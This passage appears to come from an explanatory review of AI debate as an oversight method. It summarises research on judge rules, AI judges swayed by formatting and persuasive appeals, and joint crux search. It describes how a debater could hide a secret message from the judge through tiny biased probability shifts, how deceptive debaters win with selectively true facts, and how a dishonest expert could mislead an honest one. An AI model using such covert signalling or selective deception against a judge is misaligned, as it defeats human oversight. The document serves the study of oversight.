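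In a simple version of the argument, a program searches a list for any marked entry. Three marked entries are in one half of the list and one is in the other. If the program searches at random, any marked entry it returns is correct, but three times out of four it comes from the half with more marks, so the answer gives some information about where the marks are. A program could also favor one half on purpose to send a message, and its answers would still be correct.

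The main proof concerns a debate about a long calculation that involves chance. At each step, one debater states the probability that the next digit is a 1. The judge checks this figure only if the opponent challenges it. The check relies on random samples, so the judge has to allow small errors. A debater can therefore send a secret yes-or-no message by making every figure slightly too high for "yes" or slightly too low for "no".

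If the debater shifts each figure by Δ over *T* steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until the message is clear. Similarly, one toss of a slightly biased coin reveals almost nothing about the bias, but thousands of tosses can reveal it. Holland and colleagues prove that a small enough shift hardly affects the debater's chance of winning.

By their formula, the shift Δ must be below 1/2,400 even for the calculations least sensitive to errors. If each step is close to a fair coin toss, making the message clear would take on the order of millions of steps. A debate with three short speeches has far fewer steps, although each sentence offers many more choices than a single digit does.

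As a partial solution, Holland and colleagues propose also letting the opponent challenge the average error over a series of recent steps, which can expose a shift too small to detect in any single step. This gives the judge more to check and catches only errors that persist in one direction. In an ordinary debate, Alice might similarly object that every fact Bob has chosen comes from one side of the record.

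The paper does not show that selective honesty helps false answers win, because it contains no experiments and the verdict stays correct when the hidden shift is small. Irving and colleagues' image experiment is better evidence, since the liar sometimes won while revealing only true pixels. If selected facts serve deceptive debaters nearly as well as stories do, a ban will do little to stop them.

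### Rules that fall short of a ban

Designers could allow analogies but require debaters to state which parts of the two cases correspond and how the cases differ in relevant ways. The prosecutor who used the Statue of Liberty analogy would have had to say that the pieces stood for evidence and the statue for the crime, and that jurors already knew what the statue looked like. A deceptive debater might leave out the difference that mattered, but the opponent could point it out. Nobody seems to have tested this rule in AI debate.

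*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used other rules about how to argue. Its AI debaters had to say whether each claim rested on evidence or on a principle, and quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it. The judging criteria also favored evidence and logic over rhetorical style. But the study was about overconfidence and did not compare these debates with unrestricted ones, so its results can't show whether the rules improved judges' decisions.

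In one study, both sides finished more than 75% confident of winning in 61.7% of debates between different models. A debater that overrates its case may refuse to concede a point that it should, which is a problem for any rule that relies on such concessions.

Alternatively, a third model could rewrite both sides' speeches in the same neutral style. This could at least remove differences in formatting, which strongly influence some AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with added formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models preferred the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people.

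Rewriting an analogy is harder, because the rewriter has to decide whether the comparison is decoration or part of the argument. A rewriter that removes a precedent or changes what a witness said may damage the honest side's case. No published debate experiment appears to have tried neutral rewriting.

Judges could also rate the evidence item by item. This may weaken a story's influence, but it made jurors favor whoever spoke last. Soumik tested a related method in which AI judges scored each answer on five criteria, including accuracy and relevance, and explained their reasoning step by step. They judged every pair of answers twice, once in each order.

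This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other three models had smaller gains. However, people can prefer a misleading answer, so a judge that agrees with them more often is not necessarily more accurate.

The simplest rule is to tell the judge to ignore persuasive language. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested AI judges on incorrect solutions to math problems, adding short appeals such as a claim that an expert had checked the solution. All 14 judges were susceptible and often gave these solutions higher scores. Instructions designed to counter the appeals only partly reduced their effect.

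None of the seven kinds of appeal was an analogy or a full story. An appeal to pity, which mentioned the effort and difficult circumstances behind the solution, was the closest to a sad story and the least effective of the seven. In the main results for four judges, it raised the average score in 7 of 24 tests, compared with 22 for claims that the solution matched reasoning the judge had approved before.

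Instructions may matter less when the judge hears both sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing skeptical wording from a judge's instructions raised its score by more than 8 points when it heard from one adviser, but by only 1.4 points after a full debate. A larger judge's scores hardly changed in either case. The wording was about skepticism, not style, so this is only indirect evidence about telling judges to ignore rhetoric.

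Removing the wording also reduced debate's advantage over consultancy by 6.7 points for the smaller judge. Part of that advantage had apparently come from the wording making the judge too suspicious of a single adviser.

### Searching for the point in dispute

Designers could also drop the contest and ask the AI systems to resolve their disagreement together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AI experts look for the crux, the premise or step where they disagreed. After each exchange, an expert could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

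The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one expert was initially right. The table shows average accuracy for two pairs of experts.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Joint search | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
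| Stronger expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Joint search beat debate by 12.9 percentage points overall, but most of that gain came from the second pair of experts. Separate advice also beat debate, so some of the gain may come from avoiding a contest rather than searching for the crux. Always accepting the stronger expert's first answer would have done slightly better than joint search overall, although a judge might not know which expert was stronger.

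Joint search also leaves the judge with little to do. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Almost all of its mistakes therefore came from accepting a wrong answer the experts had agreed on. In tests with the first pair of experts, joint search helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

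Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are trying to find the truth, but acknowledge that a dishonest expert could undermine either method. In a debate, the honest expert keeps arguing for the true answer even if the dishonest one tells a convincing story. In a joint search, the same story might persuade the honest expert to change its answer, and the judge would then see both experts agree on the false answer.
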